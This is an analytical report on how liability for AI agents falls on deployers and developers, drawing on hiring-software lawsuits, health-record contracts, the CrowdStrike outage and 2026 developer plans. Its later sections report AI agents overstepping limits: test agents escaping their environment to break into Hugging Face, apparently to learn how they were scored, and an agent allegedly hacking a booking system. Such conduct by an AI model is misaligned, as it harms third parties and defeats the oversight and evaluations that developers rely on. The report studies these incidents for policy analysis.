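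Factories may be a poor guide to how liability would affect businesses' use of agents, however. Akey and Appel point out that the costs of cleaning up and preventing ground pollution are often fixed, so they do not make each extra unit of output more expensive. A business's expected liability for an agent probably rises with each task the agent performs. Liability could therefore reduce the use of agents even though it had no clear effect on factories' output.

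The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a larger figure, 39% more toxic emissions for each additional layer in a corporate group. This could mean that extra layers encourage pollution, or that companies put their dirtiest plants behind more layers.

A business could use the same methods to benefit from an AI agent while avoiding liability, by running the agent through a subsidiary or hiring a small contractor to run it. If the subsidiary or contractor could not pay for the harm the agent caused, the judgment-proof problem would return. The business might still be liable to its customers under its contracts with them, so these methods would work best when the victims had no contract with the business.

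### How closely AI developers resemble device makers

Device makers serve specialised markets. A company that makes only surgical instruments depends on surgeons, and would lose a fifth of its sales if liability led them to cut their spending by a fifth. An AI developer sells the same model to hospitals, banks, shops and software companies. If hospitals provided 5% of its revenue and made the same cut, its revenue would fall by only 1%.

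Medicine is also more heavily regulated. Makers of the riskiest devices must show the FDA evidence of safety before selling them, and hospitals and manufacturers report problems afterwards. Doctors can therefore often tell which devices are safer, and in Hay and Spier's model, user liability encourages safety when users can tell this. Deployers of AI agents have much less information, so the damage-cap study may overstate how strongly their liability would reward safer agents.

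Patents are an imperfect measure of research in medicine or AI, because they show that someone had an idea worth protecting but not how much money or effort went into it. In medicine they at least distinguish fairly well between kinds of product, such as CT scanners and MRI machines. That is harder in AI, because a new training method might improve both agents and tools, and a developer may prefer to keep it secret. Researchers studying AI developers would need to know how the companies divide their staff and computing power, which they seldom disclose in detail.

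Deployer liability could still have a large effect on a general-purpose developer if it reduced demand in many industries at once. The developer would then have a reason to fix problems that most of its customers share, such as agents that ignore instructions. It would have less reason to develop a tool just for hospitals, because that would help only a small part of its business. Companies that build medical products on its models would gain much more from such a tool, so any shift in research towards tools might appear among them first.

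## Case histories of software suppliers whose customers were liable

Employers, hospitals and airlines have for years been liable to others when software they bought went wrong. The suppliers of that software were in much the same position as today's AI developers. Court rulings, contracts and the suppliers' own accounts show in more detail than patent counts what those suppliers changed in response.

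### Hiring software and the four-fifths rule

American employers can be liable for a selection method that disadvantages a racial group or one sex, even if they did not intend it. Buying the method from another company is no defence. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes an employment lawyer who says the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, has made it very clear that employers are liable for their vendors' mistakes. The EEOC has since cut back its work on unintentional discrimination, but applicants can still sue.

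Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, an employer risks a claim if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. An employer that advances 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75, which falls below the threshold. The employer can defend its selection method by showing that the method is valid, meaning that it measures something that matters for the job, and that the business needs it. The employer can still lose if an applicant identifies another method that would have worked about as well with less effect on the group.

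Vendors built their products around this exposure. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites of 18 companies that sold automated assessments of job applicants. Fifteen mentioned bias, adverse impact or legal compliance, and three of those cited the four-fifths rule. Only five offered any information or claim about validity. Some vendors may have had unpublished validity studies, but the emphasis on bias and compliance makes commercial sense, because an employer whose test passes the four-fifths rule may never have to prove that the test works.

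Vendors such as HireVue and pymetrics checked a model for adverse impact before releasing it. If the model failed, they removed inputs that contributed to the adverse impact and retrained it. They applied the same model to everyone, because scoring applicants differently by race would itself be illegal. This was safety investment, and a fairly clear example of customers' liability affecting a supplier through sales. HireVue also stopped analysing applicants' faces in video interviews, though it went on using AI to assess what they said. It announced the change in January 2021, after a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and much public criticism.

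The tests did not work as well as the vendors' claims suggested. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, pymetrics' models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to analyse, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. Only 40% of applicants had reported their race, and failing the rule does not prove unlawful discrimination. Still, pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model, so a model that passes on the vendor's test data can evidently fail on actual applicants.

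### When applicants sued the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

| Date | Development in *Mobley v. Workday* |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Court lets Mobley sue Workday as the employers' agent, but dismisses claims of intentional discrimination |
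| May 2025 | Court provisionally allows applicants aged 40 and over to join one age-discrimination claim |
| March 2026 | Court rules that job applicants can sue over unintentional age discrimination |
| May 2026 | Court lets Workday keep its bias tests secret |
| June 2026 | Court allows claims under California law |
| July 2026 | Court refuses Workday an immediate appeal on the March ruling |
| November 2026 | Workday asks the court to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined |

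The July 2024 ruling bears most directly on the choice between agents and tools. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a vendor can be liable if employers have delegated a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older applicants would not be liable, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Lin also imagined a vendor whose tool rejected graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. If vendors could never be agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case, because the employers would not have known about it.

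Making software less autonomous by leaving the final decision to a person may not protect its vendor from liability. Workday argued that its system could not reject anyone without the employer's participation. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin answered that participating in the decision is broader than rejecting people automatically. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter could therefore expose its vendor to much the same claim as an agent that rejects them, and to be safe the vendor would have to reduce the tool to little more than a spreadsheet.

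Workday kept automating recruitment after it was sued. In 2024 it bought HiredScore, whose software rates applications and finds past applicants for new jobs. In 2025 it bought Paradox, which makes a conversational AI system that screens candidates and schedules interviews. Workday told HR Dive that customers keep full control of hiring and that it designs its tools around human oversight. The lawsuit may have influenced how Workday describes and tests these products.

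Workday tests for bias, but outsiders cannot see the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that lawyer-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it for legal advice, not business use. Such privilege lets a company investigate risks without handing evidence to its opponents, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that companies will avoid looking for them. But a company can protect the privilege more easily if it keeps the results from the engineers and customers who could use them. California's employment regulations encourage more openness. Since October 2025, an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, can count as evidence in a discrimination case.

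Workday's contract gives employers ownership of their content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The court therefore found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data and could not be made to produce it. Neither Workday nor any single employer has the full record of what the software did.

The June 2026 ruling gave victims a more direct claim against the supplier. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin held that California law makes Workday liable for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. If that view prevails, the supplier will have to pay regardless of what its customers' contracts allow them to recover from it. An early appeal was refused two weeks later, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

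The applicants have yet to prove that the software discriminated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday now argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

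States have meanwhile kept employers responsible. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Vendors of hiring software now face pressure from both liable customers and applicants, so it is hard to attribute what they do next to their customers' liability alone.

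### Health records and the hold-harmless clause

When an electronic health record displays the wrong dose and a doctor prescribes it, the patient ordinarily sues the doctor or the hospital. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described how vendors used contracts to keep liability with these customers. Under "hold harmless" clauses, hospitals and doctors agreed not to pass the cost of a claim to the vendor, even if a fault in the software had contributed to the injury. The justification was that trained clinicians should notice and correct the software's errors.

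That argument is reasonable for an obviously absurd dose. It is much weaker for an error that looks normal, such as an allergy missing from the record, because the clinician relies on the record to know about allergies. Koppel and Kreda also objected to contract terms that stopped hospitals from telling others about faults. Under those terms, a hospital could be liable for a defect that another hospital had already found.

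In 2010 the American Medical Informatics Association, a professional society, took up the criticism and called hold-harmless clauses unethical where they excuse vendors from responsibility for defects in their own software. Vendors had little commercial reason to drop such clauses. Under a 2009 law, the federal government began paying hospitals that adopted electronic records in 2011, and it later cut payments to those that didn't. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. Few hospitals would refuse a system over its liability terms, and switching vendors afterwards was slow and expensive.

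The secrecy terms proved easier to change than the liability terms. In 2015 *Politico* obtained 11 contracts between health systems and large vendors and found broad confidentiality clauses in all but one. Congress restricted such clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and a 2020 regulation specified that vendors of certified systems may not stop customers from discussing safety problems. Neither measure banned hold-harmless clauses, so hospitals might still have to pay for injuries caused by a fault, even though they could now warn each other about it.

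Electronic health record systems did become safer, but slowly. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen et al., 2020) reports results from a test in which hospitals enter dangerous drug orders for imaginary patients. The software caught 54% of the problems in 2009 and 66% in 2018. Hospitals configure their own warnings, so vendors are only partly responsible for the improvement and for the third of problems still missed. The study has no comparison group of vendors that had to pay for errors, so it cannot show how much faster the software would have improved if vendors had been liable.

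Vendors' worries about their own liability made one aspect of design worse. Kesselheim and colleagues (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems Could Be Modified to Reduce "Alert Fatigue"*, found that vendors sharply limited customers' ability to remove warnings because they feared lawsuits over a warning that someone had switched off. Doctors who see too many trivial warnings start to ignore the serious ones. Makers of AI agents could repeat this mistake by having agents ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

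Direct enforcement had a quicker effect on one vendor. In 2017 eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle the US government's allegations that it had cheated to get its software certified. According to the government, the company had programmed in only the drug codes needed to pass the test, when the software should have been able to retrieve any code from a full database. The settlement also required the company to give customers a corrected version for free. The case is a warning that a supplier can sometimes pass a clear test without doing the work the test is meant to measure.

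Hospitals face the same contractual problem with medical AI. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, warned that developers may use disclaimers and hold-harmless terms to shift liability to hospitals. They advised hospitals to bargain for better terms while many developers were competing for their business. In October 2025 Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, warned that when AI harms patients, hospitals and developers may blame each other, under contracts that have already reallocated the liability. Hospitals seldom publish these contracts, so outsiders can't measure how many won better terms in 2025 or 2026. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model on OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard terms is subject to the 12-month cap described earlier.

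The Joint Commission, hospitals' main accreditation body, has so far focused its guidance on what hospitals themselves should do. In September 2025, the commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, recommended that hospitals monitor AI tools after installing them and report safety problems confidentially. These reports could help buyers identify unsafe products even if their contracts don't improve.

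Regulation may have influenced the autonomy of medical software more than contracts did. The Cures Act exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, on condition that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A vendor that wants to avoid device regulation has a reason to build a tool that shows doctors how it reached its recommendations. The hold-harmless clause gives no comparable incentive, because it protects the vendor from liability however the product works.

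### CrowdStrike and Delta

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system and receives frequent automatic updates. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update made Falcon look for 21 inputs when it had only 20, so it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows on about 8.5 million machines.

Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at about $500 million, including lost revenue and the cost of looking after passengers. Federal rules required it to refund passengers for cancelled flights, whoever had caused the failure. Some passengers brought a proposed class action against Delta over refunds. Others sued CrowdStrike in Texas, but a federal judge dismissed their case in June 2025 because federal airline law barred the claims. The US government also investigated Delta's handling of the disruption but has since closed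 the inquiry, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

CrowdStrike's lawyers said that its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of the loss Delta claimed. Even a very large airline had evidently accepted a low cap when it bought the software.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging gross negligence among other claims. In Georgia, gross negligence means failing to take even slight care. A liability cap generally does not protect a company from such a claim. CrowdStrike replied that Delta's own decisions and old technology had prolonged the disruption, and pointed out that other airlines recovered faster. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue most of its case, including the claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. She noted Delta's allegation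 that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. She did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or how much it might owe.

Insurance absorbed some of the loss elsewhere. Several insurers shared United Airlines' cyber cover, and Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven paid while one, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share. Homesite has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing. It argues that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. An airline whose insurers pay has less need to pursue its supplier, although the insurers may take over its claim.

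CrowdStrike announced its main changes within three weeks of the crash. It added a check for the mismatch that caused the crash, expanded its testing and hired outside experts to review its code. It also began releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault would appear on a few machines first, and gave customers more control over when they received them. CrowdStrike announced these changes after Delta had hired lawyers but before it sued. The embarrassment of a worldwide failure and the risk of losing customers were probably enough to prompt them.

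The commercial cost was noticeable but modest. CrowdStrike offered customers extra products and flexible terms, which it expected to reduce subscription revenue by about $60 million over two quarters. That was at least six times the maximum it said it could owe Delta. But it kept about 97% of its subscription business, and its revenue for the year to January 2025 grew by 29%, to $3.95 billion.

Most of the changes were safety investments. Staged updates and customer controls also made the product slightly less autonomous, because customers could now hold back some updates that used to arrive automatically. Microsoft began a deeper redesign, working with CrowdStrike and its competitors on ways to run security software outside the most sensitive part of Windows. The equivalent for an AI agent would be giving it narrower permissions. CrowdStrike still pursued automation, and in September 2025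 it announced a group of AI agents to do work that security analysts normally do.

### Why the suppliers responded differently

| | Hiring software | Health records | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faced the first claims | Employers, later also Workday | Doctors and hospitals | Airlines and other customers |
| What the contract did | Workday's left applicant data with employers | Customers held vendors harmless | Capped the supplier's liability |
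| Main change by the supplier | Bias tests and adjusted models | Gradual improvements, many warnings | Staged updates and more testing |
| Safety investment | Yes | Some, cause unclear | Yes |
| Less autonomy | Little | Little sign of it from liability | Slightly |
| New research direction | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |

A clear legal test helped most in hiring. A vendor could calculate the four-fifths ratio before selling a model, and an employer could ask for the result without understanding how the model worked. Health record software had no similar measure of safety, and AI agents don't have one either. A deployer can ask for an agent that won't delete the wrong database, but no legal standard yet defines an acceptable failure rate.

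CrowdStrike's customers had no such test, but they hardly needed one because everyone could see which update had failed, and every affected customer learned about it on the same day. Faults in health record software were harder to identify. A patient's injury might have come from the software, the hospital's settings or the doctor, and confidentiality clauses kept hospitals from comparing their experiences. PocketOS's deleted database was as obvious as a crashed computer, but an agent that gives a few customers the wrong price is harder to detect, as faults in health record software were.

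Bargaining power is harder to assess because it changes over time. Hospitals had little while federal payments were pushing them to buy. Delta had enough money and lawyers to negotiate but still agreed to a low cap on CrowdStrike's liability. CrowdStrike's customers got better terms mainly after the outage, when the company feared losing them. AI developers likewise offered copyright indemnities when they feared losing sales.

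Three cases are too few to establish which condition matters most. Hiring software had a clear test and CrowdStrike had a visible failure, but the two cases differ in many other ways. Health records lacked both conditions for years, and a subsidy also distorted demand for them. Other industries might have given a different ranking.

Three cases also cannot rule out an effect on research direction. If suppliers changed direction in 30% of all such industries, a random sample of three would include none of those industries about one time in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). These three are not a random sample, because all three products survived long enough to generate lawsuits and published research. A product that a supplier abandoned because customers feared the liability might leave no public record.

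Amazon's experience suggests that such cases exist, although it involved no customer or contract. Amazon built an experimental system to rate job applicants and abandoned it after finding that it was biased against women. It was developing the system for its own recruiters, so any liability would have fallen on the company doing the research.

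## What AI developers research in 2026 and who pays for it

The clearest sign of a move from agents to tools would be a lasting fall in the share of staff, money and especially computing power used to train models to carry out long tasks alone. Without those figures, outsiders have to rely on releases and stated goals, which are weaker evidence. A new drafting assistant doesn't show a change in research direction if it runs on the same general model as the company's agents. A company can also keep announcing a goal after its researchers have stopped pursuing it.

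On the public evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic are both putting more into agents.

### What the developers say they are building

OpenAI gives the most specific goal in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, working under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The company also said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. A system that only answered questions could do neither job, because research involves writing code, running experiments and fixing whatever breaks.

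In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so this does not mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users.

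In October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company wants to go beyond answering questions and writing code, to millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last for weeks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this would give up agents only if liability were a bigger threat to it than falling behind.

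Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported that Anthropic expects that customers and users may bring claims over what agents do, under law that is still uncertain. Franzen noted that Anthropic also told investors that its contractual limits on liability might not hold up and that insurance might not cover some of the losses. If courts refused to enforce those limits, Anthropic could bear far more of a customer's loss than the 4% in the earlier example.

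Warnings like these are partly routine, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk. Anthropic gave them more space than most companies do. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Anthropic put the warnings in the same document as its plan for more autonomous agents, so it apparently sees the liability as a cost of the plan rather than a reason to choose another.

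Outside shareholders would find it hard to change that choice. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally elects most of the directors.

Deployer liability could still be slowing agent research. Suppose a developer increased its spending on agents by 50% this year but would have increased it by 60% if its customers faced no liability. An outsider would see only the 50% rise. Outsiders also have no good comparison group, because the leading developers sell similar products in the same countries under the same laws. EU countries will write the EU's new product liability rules into national law at different times, but comparing those countries won't help much, because a developer trains one model for all of them.

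OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki was worried about the danger created by faster progress. He did not mention customers' legal bills. This is consistent with OpenAI's worries coming from elsewhere, but it proves little because legal bills would be an odd thing to mention in such an appeal.

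### How much business customers could matter

If deployers stopped buying agents, both companies would notice quickly.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Business customers' share | Just over half | About 80% (October 2025) |
| Sales through some cloud partners | Counts only its own share | Counts the full price |

OpenAI's figures come from its president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the growth in business revenue to products that include agentic coding tools. Anthropic's quarterly figure comes from Mowshowitz, and Anthropic gave Reuters the 80% figure in 2025.

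The two totals are not comparable because the companies count sales through partners differently. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. For sales through certain partners, OpenAI records only the share it receives. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $67 billion a year, so the companies are probably about the same size.

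For now, business demand is pulling both OpenAI and Anthropic towards agents. OpenAI is promoting its coding agent, Codex, to win business customers from Anthropic, and its business revenue doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic put the annualised revenue of its coding agent, Claude Code, at more than $2.5 billion, about 18% of its $14 billion total. This understates Anthropic's revenue from agents, because many customers build their own agents on its models.

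A moderate fall in demand would be expensive but easy to overlook. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, from about $11.6 billion. If worries about liability had already cut business customers' spending by a tenth, the company would have lost about $1.5 billion that quarter, and its revenue would otherwise have grown by about 58%. A company in that position would gain from making its agents safer, since winning back the lost sales would be worth about $6 billion a year. It would have little reason to think that customers wanted something other than agents.

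The revenue also seems to be concentrated where liability to outsiders is lower. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that users of Anthropic's enterprise product who do not write code each cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, or less than $900,000 a year for 1,000 users. Such employees might use an agent to answer customers or approve refunds, where a mistake can hurt someone outside the firm. A coding agent's mistakes more often hurt the firm that uses it, as happened to PocketOS, although its customers suffered too.

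Customers matter more over several years. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Cash covers about a sixth of those commitments, so customers or investors must pay for the rest. A lasting collapse in business demand for agents would reduce how much research Anthropic could afford, whatever its founders wanted to study.

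### Agents that never reach a customer

Developers also build agents for their own researchers, and a customer's liability for deploying an agent does not lower the agent's value for this internal use. For example, a bank that fears lawsuits may offer less for an agent, but the same agent is worth just as much to OpenAI's own researchers.

That internal use is already large. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its agents did 3.1 standard workdays of work for every workday of its research staff. Until June, the agents had done less work than the staff. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. By the November update, the figure was $2,400 a day, more than an average non-coding user of Anthropic's enterprise product spends in two and a half years. People still had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would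 take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

Because of this internal demand, a developer might continue its agent research even if deployer liability made agents unprofitable to sell. It could sell narrow tools to cautious businesses and keep its best agents for itself, changing its products without changing the direction of its research.

An internal agent can still injure outsiders, but product liability law will probably not cover the harm. Ramakrishnan explains that it applies to harm from products that a company sells or distributes, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers has not sold or distributed it. This holds even if courts decide that AI models count as products.

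In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer keeps a model to itself but has it promote the company's chatbots on public message boards. While chatting with one man, the model agrees with his delusions about his brother, and he attacks the brother. The brother has no product liability claim because the developer never sold or distributed the model. He can sue for negligence, but he has to show what the developer did wrong.

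The same gap appears when a thief steals a model from a developer that guarded it poorly, or when a developer lends a model to an outside tester who misuses it. Courts could extend product liability to these cases, as some have done for leased goods. Ramakrishnan thinks this would cause problems in other cases, because product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. If giving a model away with no commercial motive counted as distribution, a hobbyist who put a free model into a small app could become liable for its defects.

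Ramakrishnan would rather adjust negligence law. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Both the brother in the example and a company hacked by someone else's internal agent could use this rule.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The second of those cases has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when many of them escaped the test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had taken part. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

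Responsibility was less divided in the Hugging Face case than in most agent accidents. OpenAI had trained the model, set the task and run the agents, so it was both developer and deployer. It also had no customer whose contract could shift the cost elsewhere. By contrast, Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. Several parties could blame each other in that case, as they could with PocketOS.

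More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its documents about the incident, according to Axios. California sued on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

By then, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised its own research systems, it shut down a service it used for training, then brought it back with heavy restrictions. It also extended its monitoring and began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The lawsuit cannot have caused these measures, which came more than three months earlier. The prospect of one may have contributed, along with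 embarrassment and the risk to OpenAI's own computers.

These were safety investments, and the pause also took time away from research. OpenAI's stated direction did not change, though, and in September it repeated its aim of an automated researcher. OpenAI was under much more direct pressure than a customer with a capped claim could exert, so the case gives reason to doubt that such claims would redirect its research. It is weak evidence about the effect of a large judgment, however, because OpenAI has not had to pay one.

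The aftermath also gives a rare view of how a developer moves its computing power. On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure systems. OpenAI reports that over the following week, in the training work it analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

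Those percentages imply that Astra's share of the total dropped from about 25% to 11%, while the total shrank by only about 2%. OpenAI could evidently redirect a large amount of computing power within days when one line of work became harder. Liability that made one kind of agent less profitable might have a similar effect. But the computing power went to other models in the same kind of training, and OpenAI doesn't indicate that any went to narrow tools. A developer would presumably move it to the next most valuable use, which might well be another agent.

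### Controls that business customers get

If deployers' liability is affecting developers, the effect is most likely to appear in the controls that come with agents. Developers have added many of these controls since mid-2025, some of which reduce agents' autonomy while others increase it.

| Change | What it does | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Agent asks before a purchase or similar step | Less autonomy |
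| Company-wide settings for Claude Code (August 2025) | Employer limits the tools and files an agent can use | Less autonomy, if the employer wants it |
| Anthropic's Compliance API (August 2025) | Employer can retrieve records of how staff use Claude | Safety |
| Sandboxing in Claude Code (October 2025) | Confines the agent to approved files and websites | Safety, which allows more autonomy |
| Auto mode in Claude Code (March 2026) | Software screens actions so that a person need not approve each one | More autonomy, with a safety check |
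| Merger of Claude's chat and office agent (from September 2026) | Users can hand over a long task in the middle of a chat | More autonomy |

Anthropic sells the company-wide settings and the Compliance API to businesses but not individual subscribers, which suggests that business customers asked for them. Liability may be one reason they did. An employer that has to explain an accident in court will want a record of what happened, and an employer responsible for an agent's permissions will want to set them centrally. But employers also want these features to protect secrets, satisfy auditors and control spending, so they would probably buy them under any liability rule.

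Sandboxing and auto mode show how a safety feature can lead to more autonomy. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84% in its own use. When it introduced auto mode, it said that users were approving 93% of requests. That high rate may partly reflect the kind of alert fatigue that doctors developed with health-record software, though some of the approvals were surely careful decisions. According to Franzen, Anthropic also warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with its agents. If so, a deployer that relies on approvals to limit its liability is getting less protection than it thinks.

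The merger of Claude's chat and office products probably matters most for the balance between agents and tools. The office agent, Claude Cowork, reads files, moves between applications and completes multi-step tasks. Rijo quotes Anthropic's statement that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". The merger turns a popular chat tool into a way of using an agent. If Anthropic's customers were demanding narrower products, it would more likely have kept the two apart.

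Work on reliability is harder to classify. A model that checks it has the right database before deleting it is safer, and customers will also trust it to work alone for longer. Both deployer liability and ordinary competition would therefore reward this research. If it succeeds, it will remove one of the main reasons for choosing tools over agents.

None of the six changes in the table required a developer to move its research away from agents, since most are settings or software around the model.

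### Who pays for research on systems that do not act

LawZero, the best-known attempt to build advanced AI that is not an agent, depends on donations. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded the non-profit in June 2025. It started with about $30 million, roughly what Anthropic took in every four hours in the third quarter of 2026. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the philanthropic organisations Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy.

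In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain what it observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer was. The aim is to avoid AI that pursues its own ends against people's wishes. The donors have mostly funded work on that kind of risk for years, and nothing visible suggests that businesses' liability for deleted databases or wrong refunds influenced their decision to fund this work.

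Paying customers do support some research on narrow tools. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, develops models that predict how molecules fit together, and its chemists decide what to do with the predictions. In January 2024 it announced partnerships with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis that brought in $82.5 million upfront, nearly three times LawZero's initial funding. The drug makers wanted new medicines, and this kind of demand can fund a tool that does a valuable job well, whether or not anyone fears agents.

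Deployers could yet become customers for the kind of research LawZero does. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. Businesses that are liable for their agents would have good reason to pay for that, especially if it lowered their insurance premiums. They would then be funding research on a system that does not act so that they could keep using agents.
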